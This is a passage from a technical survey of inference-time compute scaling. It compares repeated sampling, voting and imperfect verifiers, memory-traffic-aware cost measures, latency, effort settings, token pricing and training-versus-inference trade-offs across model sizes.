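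Bay and Yearick estimate when a vote will settle by computing an effective number of answers, 1/Σπ(*a*)², which equals *m* if the model chooses evenly among *m* answers. The median in their data was about 13, and they advise stopping at a small multiple of that number. The average accuracy of voting levelled off without falling, so the harm their title refers to occurs on individual problems. On a benchmark with many such problems, the average could fall too.

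Best-of-*n* is limited instead by the mix of right and wrong answers among those the reward model scores highest, because the winning sample's score tends to rise as *n* grows. Suppose a reward model gives its top score to 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 10% of all sampled answers are correct, only a quarter of the top-scoring answers are correct. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-*n* got worse with more samples because it increasingly selected answers that the reward model overrated.

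### More samples or more problems

Bay and Yearick describe a further limit, which concerns how precisely samples measure a model's average accuracy. Two samples on the same problem tend to be both right or both wrong, because they share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between them, *n* samples on a problem are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ.

For the Llama 3 models on MATH and GSM8K, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so even 10,000 samples per problem give only about as much precision as two independent samples. For the 8B model on MATH, one sample on each of the 128 problems gives a standard error of 3.9 points, and unlimited samples would reduce it only to 2.7. Adding problems is therefore the better way to make the average more precise.

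This correlation does not limit coverage or voting on any single problem. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of the 1-billion-parameter model and found that a problem's success rate barely changed between runs. After accounting for difficulty, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. This supports the coverage formulas' assumption that attempts are independent.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

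A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer can pick out a rare correct one, which voting cannot do, but most verifiers also accept some wrong answers. Let *p* be the model's success rate on a problem, and let the false-positive rate *f* be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Assume the verifier accepts every correct answer and the system samples until an answer is accepted.

An attempt is correct and passes with probability *p*, and it is wrong but passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The answer finally returned is therefore correct with probability

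*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so a larger budget cannot raise the limit.

| False-positive rate *f* | Limit for *p* = 1% | Limit for *p* = 10% | Limit for *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

At *f* = 5%, accuracy levels off at 69% for the model with a 10% success rate and at 95% for the one with a 50% success rate. The weaker model can therefore beat a single unchecked answer from the stronger one, which is right half the time, but it can't match a single answer from a model that is right more than 69% of the time.

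False positives have little effect on accuracy at small budgets. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws *k* samples and returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, accuracy is at most *k* times *f* below coverage. In the opening example, where a small model with a 10% success rate gets nine attempts, coverage is 61%. A verifier with *f* = 5% lowers accuracy to 52%, just above the large model's 50%. With *f* = 0.1%, accuracy is less than one point below coverage.

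The risk is greatest when passing answers are rare. Suppose *f* is 0.5%. If 20% of the samples on a problem pass, about 2% of the passing answers are wrong, but if only 1% pass, about half are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts checked accepted answers to mathematics problems. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed before one passed. Language models acting as judges underestimated that share.

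Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the problem on code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, then checked the passing programs against much larger sets of hidden tests. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Many weak models could not have matched one answer from GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given.

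Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The formula predicts the same pattern without this assumption, because at a fixed *f*, a lower success rate means that a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues often call this share the "false positive rate", which is different from *f*. The pattern also came largely from tasks with poor tests.

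Hassid and colleagues used the same unit tests to pick programs and to score them, so some of the small models' lead on HumanEval and MBPP may come from programs that pass the tests but are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also consider the harm done by returning a wrong program. In their model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier passes 25% of wrong programs (*f* = 25%). The first attempt yields a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one that passes 11% of the time. After two rejected attempts, the task is almost certainly hard, and the next attempt is more likely to yield a wrong program that passes (21%) than a correct one (15%).

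If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. In experiments with four models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the penalty was four times the reward. These numbers are low because of the penalty. If returning a wrong program is no worse than returning nothing, further attempts never hurt, and the figures for Llama 3.1 8B give a limit of 72%.

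Verifiers also reject correct answers. When Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on the benchmark's own list of correct Python solutions, some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results for the same program. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting correct ones only increases the number of attempts needed. Otherwise, it also lowers the limit. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, the 69% in the table falls to 53%.

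### Better and combined verifiers

Later work tries to raise the limit by making verification more accurate. *T1* (2025) uses external tools to filter out wrong solutions written by small models. It also proves, for a simplified case with two equally likely answers, that a less noisy verifier raises the accuracy of best-of-*n* for every *n* above one.

Combining verifiers can help a lot if they make different mistakes. If two verifiers each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both would accept only 0.25%. For a model with a 10% success rate, requiring both verifiers to accept an answer would raise the limit on accuracy from 69% to 98%. If the second verifier accepted half of the wrong answers that got past the first, the limit would be 82%.

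Real verifiers share many mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite Guneet Kohli's measurement of an average error correlation of about 0.39 among nine judge models, which makes the nine votes worth about two independent ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated calls to one verifier are not independent either.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines several weak verifiers. Combining them naively was not enough. Weaver clearly beat majority voting, but it narrowed the gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it by only 14.5% on average.

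A verifier's benefit also depends on the model whose answers it checks. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses both the verifier's errors and the generator's coverage to derive how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result. An equal-FLOP comparison should therefore measure the verifier's error rates separately on each model's answers, and preferably on hard problems too.

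### Adding the verifier to the budget

A reward model has to process every candidate, which adds to the FLOPs for each sample. An 8-billion-parameter reward model roughly doubles the FLOPs per sample when the candidates come from an 8-billion-parameter model, but adds only 11% when they come from a 70-billion-parameter model.

Let the small model have *n* parameters, the large one *N* and the reward model *M*. Leaving out the prompt, a scored sample from the large model takes

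(*N* + *M*) / (*n* + *M*)

times as many FLOPs as one from the small model. For Llama 3 8B and 70B, the ratio falls from 8.8 to 4.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and to 1.8 with one the size of the 70B model.

A large model that answers only once needs no reward model, so the small model gets 4.4 scored samples for the same FLOPs. In the opening example, four attempts with a 10% success rate include a correct answer only 34% of the time. The large model, at 50%, is therefore better even if the reward model always picks the correct answer when there is one. Unit tests and proof checkers use no model FLOPs, so scoring with them leaves the ratio unchanged.

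Wrong answers can also take more computation than right ones. In every set of tasks that *Give Up to Get More* (2026) examined, incorrect samples were longer than correct ones, and outputs were longer on problems with lower success rates. A budget based on average length therefore underestimates the FLOPs needed to write and check many attempts at a hard problem.

Some verifiers write out an analysis of each candidate before giving a verdict, which takes far more computation than a score. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this method with majority voting at equal FLOPs. The same model, or a version of it trained to check answers, wrote *V* analyses of each of *S* solutions, and the system returned the solution with the highest average score. If an analysis is λ times as long as a solution, the total compute is proportional to

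*S*(1 + λ*V*).

With 32 analyses per solution, each twice as long as the solution, one checked solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, checking did as well as voting while using a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much compute. The table gives checking's compute as a multiple of voting's.

| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
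|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA (science questions) | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting is thus better when compute is limited, and checking is worthwhile only after the gains from voting have levelled off. The gain from checking was largest on hard problems, where the correct answer is less likely to be the most common one. The 8B model trained to check answers needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model when it was only prompted to check them.

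Singhi and colleagues count only the tokens that the models write, and take λ from the length limits rather than measured lengths. Including the verifier's reading of each solution would raise the total only from 65 units to 66 for 32 analyses, but from 2 units to 3 for one analysis as long as the solution.

They also fitted the best split between solutions and analyses for the 8B model. The best number of solutions grows with compute *C* as *C*^0.57, and the best number of analyses per solution grows as *C*^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many analyses of each.

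A verifier that outputs only a score avoids most of this computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that, at realistic compute budgets, such verifiers are more practical than ones that write analyses.

### When coverage is the right measure

Coverage at *k* samples is a fair measure of what a user receives if the verifier's false-positive rate is far below 1/*k*. Problems that a model only starts to solve at around *k* samples have per-sample success rates near 1/*k*. For 90% of the accepted answers to such a problem to be correct, the false-positive rate must be no more than about a ninth of the success rate. At 10,000 samples, that means the verifier can accept at most about one in 90,000 wrong answers.

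Formal proofs meet this standard, so users benefit from the 8B model's lead over the 70B model on MiniF2F-MATH, as long as the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

For code, coverage is a reasonable measure at small budgets if the tests are thorough. Researchers can check whether they are by choosing programs with one set of tests and scoring them with a larger one, as Stroebl and colleagues did. Ordinary unit tests are unlikely to be strict enough at thousands of samples per problem.

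Selection accuracy, with the verifier's FLOPs included in the total, is the right measure for mathematics problems with only a final answer, because users don't have the answer key that the benchmark provides. Coverage results for MATH, GSM8K and AIME show how much a better verifier could improve accuracy, but they don't establish which model a user should run.

Coverage is least informative on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing reaches 94% coverage in ten samples.

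## Where memory traffic, waiting time and price change the comparison

FLOPs measure arithmetic, but a chip generating text often spends most of its time fetching data from memory. At equal FLOPs, Llama 3.1 8B can generate eight 16,000-token answers for each one from the 70B model. Counting memory traffic as well reduces that to about three. The ratio changes again when the models are compared at equal waiting time or equal price.

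### Why decoding waits for memory

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Each parameter takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB. The model needs about 16 billion FLOPs per token, or one FLOP per byte read. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip, can perform roughly 280 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. If it works on only one answer, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

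Servers avoid most of this waste by batching. They generate the next token of many answers at once, so one reading of the weights serves all of them. Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each answer has its own, which the chip has to reread in full for every new token. The chip performs only *h* FLOPs per byte of cache, where *h* is the number of query heads that share one set of keys and values. In Llama 3, *h* is four for the 8B model and eight for the 70B model, far below 280.

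Prefill rarely has this problem. The model processes many prompt tokens in one pass, so each weight it reads serves all of them.

### Counting memory traffic in FLOPs

Sadhukhan and colleagues combine arithmetic and memory traffic in one measure, eFLOPs ("equivalent FLOPs"). As before, *N* is the number of active parameters, *P* the prompt length, *T* the answer length and *k* the number of samples. Let *s* be the number of values the KV cache stores per token, and *I* the number of FLOPs the hardware can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. Then

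computation = 2*NkT* + *hsk*(2*PT* + *T*²),

memory traffic = *s*(2*PT* + *kT*²) bytes,

eFLOPs = computation + *I* × memory traffic.

The computation is the usual count for decoding, with a parameter term and an attention term (*hs* equals the 2*Ld* of the earlier formula). The memory traffic is the sum of the cache reads. Generating a token with *c* tokens before it requires reading *sc* values, or 2*sc* bytes, which adds up to *s*(2*PT* + *T*²) bytes over an answer of *T* tokens. The prompt's share, 2*PT*, is counted only once for all *k* samples because a server can read the prompt's cache once and use it for every sample.

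The eFLOPs formula leaves out reading the weights from memory because it assumes that a large batch shares that work. It also leaves out prefill. This hardly matters for competition problems, which have short prompts and answers of around 15,000 tokens. But for a 5,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer from Llama 3 70B, prefill would take more than twice as many eFLOPs as the formula counts. Leaving it out puts small models at a disadvantage on such tasks, because they save the most on reading the prompt.

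Adding computing time to memory-reading time assumes that the chip does one after the other. If it can do both at once, the longer of the two determines the total time. Sadhukhan and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming this overlap and found nearly the same results, with large models slightly further ahead at low budgets.

### Why small models lose their advantage

A small model has far fewer parameters than a large one, but its KV cache doesn't shrink nearly as much. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache for 1.2 GB of weights, while Qwen3-32B needs 8 GB of cache for about 64 GB of weights. The next table applies the formula to one 16,000-token answer from each model, with *I* = 280 and the prompt left out.

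| Cost of one answer (trillions of FLOPs or equivalent) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 19 | 1,020 | 53 |
| Attention computation | 29 | 270 | 9 |
| Reading the cache | 4,110 | 9,400 | 2.3 |
| Total eFLOPs | 4,160 | 10,690 | 2.6 |

By FLOPs alone, the small model gets 27 answers for one from the large model. By eFLOPs, it gets fewer than three.

The effect grows with answer length, because the cache term rises with the square of *T* and the parameter term rises linearly. Llama 3.1 70B uses about 6.5 times as many eFLOPs as the 8B model for a 500-token answer, 3.6 times as many for 4,000 tokens and 2.9 times as many for 16,000. The early experiments on repeated sampling used answers of a few hundred tokens, so counting memory traffic would change their conclusions much less than it changes those for reasoning models.

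A small model can't easily compensate by reasoning for longer, either. In Sadhukhan and colleagues' comparison, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model use as many FLOPs as about 24,000 from a 4-billion one (the ratio of the parameter counts would give 28,000). They consider 24,000 tokens enough for the 4B model to finish most tasks, while 8,000 are usually too few for the 14B model on hard ones. But when reading the cache takes up most of the budget, the 4B model gets only about 9,000 tokens for the same budget as the 14B model's 8,000.

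How much a small model loses depends on its design. Each doubling of parameters multiplies the cache by 1.18 in the Qwen3 family, 1.27 in Llama 3, 1.46 in Qwen2.5 and 1.55 in OPT, an older family from Meta. If the cache also doubled, memory traffic would not change the cost ratio. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because they reduce the parameter term but not the cache.

### A threshold near 14 billion parameters

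Sadhukhan and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and all but the smallest on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They sampled repeatedly from each model, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and separately had each model give a single answer while they varied its maximum length.

They calculated the cost from the answers the models actually wrote, using the average of *T*² as well as the average of *T*. When lengths vary, the average of *T* alone would understate the cache reading. For example, two answers of 8,000 and 24,000 tokens require 25% more cache reading than two of 16,000 tokens each.

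With one answer per problem on AIME 2024, the 14B model did better than the 4B and 8B models at equal eFLOPs, even at budgets where accuracy was below 40%. The 0.6B model was best only where accuracy was negligible. Only the 14B and 32B models benefited from answers longer than 10,000 tokens. When budgets were measured in FLOPs alone, every size was best over a substantial range.

With repeated sampling too, extra compute was better used for a larger model up to 14 billion parameters, and then for more attempts until the gains levelled off. Choosing models by eFLOPs instead of FLOPs reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The 14B model was also the best choice at almost every budget on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

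The threshold varies between model families. It was 7 billion parameters, rather than 14 billion, in a second family, the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The 7B model in that family needs only 1.75 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while the 14B model needs 6 GB, 3.4 times as much for twice the parameters. The threshold therefore moved to the last size before the jump in cache, which is good evidence that the cache drives the result. The upper end is less certain, because the 32B Qwen3 model was only 3% more accurate than the 14B on AIME 2024, a gap of one problem out of 30.

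The result also assumes a busy server with large batches. At 8,000 tokens of context, the cache for one answer from Qwen3-32B takes 2 GB, so about 32 answers must run together before the chip reads as much cache as weights. When someone runs a single answer on their own machine, the chip reads about 66 GB per token with the 32B model and 2 GB with the 0.6B model, a ratio of about 30, and the small model regains its advantage. Sadhukhan and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to local use.

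The repeated-sampling results are also based on perfect selection, where a correct answer is always chosen if one was sampled. A realistic verifier would probably strengthen the case for the larger model, since small models usually lose more of their coverage when the verifier has to pick an answer.

### Sparse attention brings small models back

Sparse attention reduces memory traffic by having each new token attend to only *B* earlier tokens. For an answer of *T* tokens, cache reading falls from *sT*² to 2*sBT* bytes, so it grows linearly with length instead of quadratically. In the example above, limiting attention to 1,024 tokens raises the cost ratio between the 32B and 0.6B models from 2.6 to about 4, and limiting it to 128 tokens raises the ratio to about 14.

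Sadhukhan and colleagues tried limits from 32 to 1,024 tokens. With sparse attention, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets. For a given model, sparse attention raised coverage or accuracy by up to 60 percentage points at low budgets and by about 5 at high ones. Ordinary attention needed more than ten times as many eFLOPs to reach the same results. As the budget grew, it was better to use most of the extra compute to generate more tokens than to raise the limit. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, each doubling of the budget increased the best limit by a factor of 1.18 and the best number of generated tokens by a factor of 1.74.

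These figures are upper bounds. The method identifies exactly which earlier tokens are most relevant, which in practice means comparing the new token with every stored key, and the analysis doesn't count this search. It also chooses the best limit and number of attempts for each problem in hindsight.

A practical version groups the cache into blocks, stores the average key of each block and reads only the blocks whose averages best match the query. It gained 45 points at low budgets and matched ordinary attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. Attending only to the most recent tokens did much worse. On NVIDIA's H200 chips, the block method increased estimated throughput by 11 to 26 times, with the largest gain for the 0.6B model. That estimate adds up measurements of single layers, since Sadhukhan and colleagues did not build a complete serving system.

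### One long answer or several short ones

Reasoning models usually use extra compute to generate a longer answer rather than more samples. For the same number of generated tokens, one long answer requires more memory traffic than several shorter ones. Dividing the tokens equally among *k* answers divides the total cache reading by *k*, because generating each token requires reading a shorter cache on average.

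A long answer is also slower, because the model generates its tokens one after another, while several answers can run in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one answer of increasing length with a majority vote among parallel answers, using the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 500 MATH problems. Voting needed about 21,600 tokens to reach about 83% accuracy, while the single answer needed about 2,500, but voting was 1.6 times faster.

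Wang and colleagues ran small batches, in which reading the weights takes up most of the time and leaves arithmetic capacity idle for extra answers to use. Going from 1 to 16 parallel answers raised accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no increase in running time. At 64 answers, the gain had mostly levelled off and the growing caches began to slow the model down. On a busy server, other users' requests would already fill the idle capacity, so generating nine times as many tokens would take up far more of the machine.

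The better option also depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special training for long reasoning, parallel answers were better even per token. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, used its tokens more efficiently in one long answer, but voting reached 80.1% within 30 seconds, while the single answer took 1.4 times as long.

Speculative decoding lets long answers use the idle arithmetic capacity too. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. A 7-billion-parameter draft model made QwQ-32B up to 1.64 times faster. With speculative decoding and parallel answers combined, s1.1-32B reached 82.3% within a minute, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached 72.4% within ten seconds. The small model is therefore the natural choice when the user can wait only a few seconds.

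Parameter count is a poor guide to waiting time. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) timed open models on a single chip, with one request at a time and 256 generated tokens. Models of the same size differed in waiting time by up to a factor of 3.5, and MiniCPM-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, was slower than Qwen2.5-14B. The chip has to process layers in sequence but can parallelise the work within a layer, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters.

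A model that takes longer per token can also finish a task sooner if it needs fewer tokens. In OpenAI's latency simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tokens were much cheaper, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task.

### Effort settings

Most developers now let users choose how long a model reasons, so a single model has a curve of quality against cost. The next table gives figures for GPT-6 Astra from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The token count is the total for the firm's index of general ability, and the wait is the time before the first token of the answer appears.

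| Effort | Index score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task | Wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

Going from low to medium effort increases the number of tokens by 77% and the score by nine points. Going from high to maximum effort more than doubles the number of tokens and adds two points. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on their effort settings. Someone who tests a large model only at maximum effort will overstate how many tokens it needs to reach most of its quality.

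The returns also differ across models and tasks. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several effort levels on 820 problems that combine different kinds of reasoning. It estimated each configuration's ability on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about three units. From low to high effort, Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 and GPT 5.4 gained 0.62, which is about as much as the difference between two frontier models. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from its last step up in effort, which is within the margin of error.

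Averaged across models, raising effort from medium to high added 0.26 on logical reasoning and about half as much on world knowledge. This fits the earlier observation that extra tokens help with a derivation but can't supply a missing fact. However, the gains per level don't show which model gains more per FLOP, because each developer defines its own levels and "high" can mean very different numbers of tokens in two models.

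Models are also poor at dividing a token budget among problems. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones. At 20 questions, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, while the correlation with its point value was only 0.11. The five models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves worked seriously on 80% of the questions in the short exams and 40% in the long ones. When asked to plan, the models spread their tokens more evenly but still didn't favor the questions worth more points. If a budget covers many problems, software outside the model should probably divide it.

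### Price per token

Users of commercial services pay by the token, and for proprietary models the price is often the only cost they can observe. In an early price comparison, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested two models on the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. Five runs per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one run per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Each DeepSeek run cost about 0.7 cents and each Claude run 17 cents, so the Claude budget would have paid for more than 20 DeepSeek runs per bug.

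The 29.6% is coverage, however, and a user wouldn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to identify the successful run. Choosing among the five at random would solve about 15.9%, the same as a single DeepSeek run. To match Claude, a selection method would have to capture nearly 80% of the gain from 15.9% to 29.6%. The price difference leaves plenty of money for a verifier, if one that accurate exists.

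Within one open family, price can follow parameter count quite closely. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, list these prices for Qwen3 models, assuming four input tokens for each output token:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Price relative to 4B | Parameters relative to 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | $0.09 | 1.8 | 2 |
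| Qwen3-14B | $0.16 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.36 | 7.2 | 8 |

These prices don't reflect the memory traffic of long answers. A 16,000-token answer from the 32B model takes only about twice as many eFLOPs as one from the 4B model, but at these rates it costs seven times as much. A comparison by price can therefore favour the small model even when the large one would make better use of the hardware.

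Alazraki and colleagues ran the same models as agents on 753 search and coding tasks, which they sorted by how long human experts needed. On tasks that took experts a few seconds, the 4B agent's success rate was about 90% of the 32B agent's. On the longest tasks, which took experts up to an hour, that share fell to 25% for search and 17% for coding. The larger agents didn't consistently write less, so shorter outputs didn't offset their higher price.

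Even on the longest tasks, the 32B agent was only four to six times as likely to succeed as the 4B agent, and its tokens cost 7.2 times as much. The rule for a single problem would still favour repeated runs of the 4B agent if something could recognise a correct result, but an open-ended search has no unit tests to do this. Averages can also mislead here, as they did for Code Llama. For single runs, Alazraki and colleagues had the agents submit short plans and used these to pick an agent for each task. This cut spending by 42% on search and 25% on coding, with slightly higher success rates than using the 32B agent for everything.

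Price is a much weaker indicator of model size across developers, because it also depends on profit margins, hardware and competition. OpenAI halved the price when it replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts, and a smaller model, cheaper serving or a lower margin could each explain the cut.

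### Cached input

Agents process far more tokens than they generate, because each turn sends the history back to the model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, at maximum effort, the model processed 1.68 billion input tokens on the index and generated 54.3 million output tokens, a ratio of about 31 to 1.

Services charge less for input that is still in their cache. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a 90% discount for GPT-6 Astra, with a 25% surcharge for storing new text. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, running the index would cost about $19,500 without caching and about $4,400 if every input token came from the cache. The actual cost is between these two figures, because text can't come from the cache the first time it is sent.

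The discount on cached input can matter as much as the list price. GPT-6.2 Astra's list price per token is 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its price for cached input fell further, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. With the same tokens and all input cached, the bill would fall by 35%. A price comparison between models should use each model's actual mix of new input, cached input and output.

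### Cost per task

Cost per task depends on token prices and on how many tokens a model uses. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol's ordinary tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's and its cached input a tenth as much, so price alone could explain the whole difference in cost per task.

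The two models may still differ on specific tasks despite their equal index scores. On a separate coding index, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below the version it replaced. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop mainly to a test of questions about code, where the new model more often left out key facts.

Costs per task are comparable only within one version of the index. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on the version used in September and $6.24 on the later one. Effort affects cost nearly as much as the choice of model does. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per task on the later version.

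A middle-sized model may never be the best choice at any price. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) compared the three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI offered in July 2026 at all effort levels. For every setting of Terra, the middle version, either Sol or Luna was more capable at no extra cost or equally capable for less. This doesn't show in the results at maximum effort alone, where Sol, the most expensive, scored 59, Terra scored 55 at about half Sol's cost, and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). The 34B Code Llama model was likewise never the best choice when models were compared by FLOPs.

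Indexes of this kind don't show what several attempts with a cheaper model would achieve. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for that comparison on 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. Seven models each attempted every task three times. An automatic verifier scored the results from 0 to 1, so a user could pick the best one. One run with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 on average and scored 0.739. Three runs with GPT-5.5 cost about $50, and the best of them scored 0.772 on average.

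The cheapest models also did well by this measure. Three runs of LongCat-2.0 cost about $12, at $3.90 each, and every model's best of three averaged at least 0.668. A single run of GPT-5.5 cost $16.50 and scored 0.663. Li and colleagues priced all input without cache discounts, so the actual costs were probably lower, and the cost ratios between models could differ.

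## Including the cost of training

The comparisons so far have counted only inference compute. That is enough for a user choosing between two released models, because the choice doesn't change how much compute was used to train them. But a developer deciding which model to build also has to count training compute.

Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. Two are for the forward pass, which is the same computation as in inference, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024). That comes to about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the 8B model and 6.4 × 10²⁴ for the 70B. The difference is enough compute for the 8B model to generate about 700 billion answers of 500 tokens each. A developer who trains only the 8B model can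 use that compute for extra attempts. Once both models are trained, the developer, like a user, only has inference compute to compare.

### The exchange rule

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, worked out how many extra attempts this allows. Suppose the small model has *N* parameters, the large one has *MN*, and both train on *D* tokens. Over its lifetime the large model would generate *RD* tokens, answering every question once, so *R* is the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens. If the small model generates *x* times as many tokens as that, the two totals are equal when

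6*ND* + 2*N*(*xRD*) = 6*MND* + 2*MN*(*RD*).

Dividing by 2*ND* gives 3 + *xR* = 3*M* + *MR*, and therefore

*x* = *M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*.

The first term is the user's cost ratio, since *r* = *M* here. The second is the training compute saved divided by the number of questions the model will ever answer, so it shrinks toward zero as that number grows.

For *M* = 14, the small model gets about 258 times the inference compute at *R* = 0.16, 63 times at *R* = 0.79 and 16 times at *R* = 22. The small model can do a lot of inference even when *R* is low. At *R* = 0.16, it has to generate 41 times as many tokens as it trained on to use all of that compute.

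The rule assumes that the developer makes the model larger without adding data. Snell and colleagues chose this case because Meta built its Llama models that way, and they left the alternative to future work. The algebra extends easily. If the larger model takes *t* times the training compute and *r* times the compute per token, then

*x* = *r* + 3(*t* − 1)/*R*,

with *R* still measured against the small model's training tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with 14 times the training compute would use about 3.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the data.

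| *R* | Small model's multiplier, 14 times the parameters and the same data | Multiplier, 3.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 247 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 53 |
| 22 | 16 | 5.5 |

The difference hardly matters at low *R*, but at high *R* the small model gets about two thirds fewer attempts, because a larger model with only 3.7 times the parameters takes much less compute to run.

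### PaLM 2 on easy and hard problems

Snell and colleagues applied the rule to a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family and a version about 14 times larger, using 500 MATH problems. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 samples. The large model answered each problem once, at temperature zero. The small model used its extra compute in one of two ways. In the first, it was fine-tuned to revise its own earlier answers, and a verifier or a vote picked one. In the second, a reward model scored individual solution steps to guide a search. For each difficulty group, they used the settings that had worked best on other problems in that group.

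Extra inference with the small model was usually better on easy and medium problems, or at low *R*, while the larger model was usually better on hard problems, or at high *R*. On the hardest group, extra inference barely helped. This fits the earlier rule for single problems, since 16 or even 258 attempts are of little use if the success rate per attempt is close to zero.

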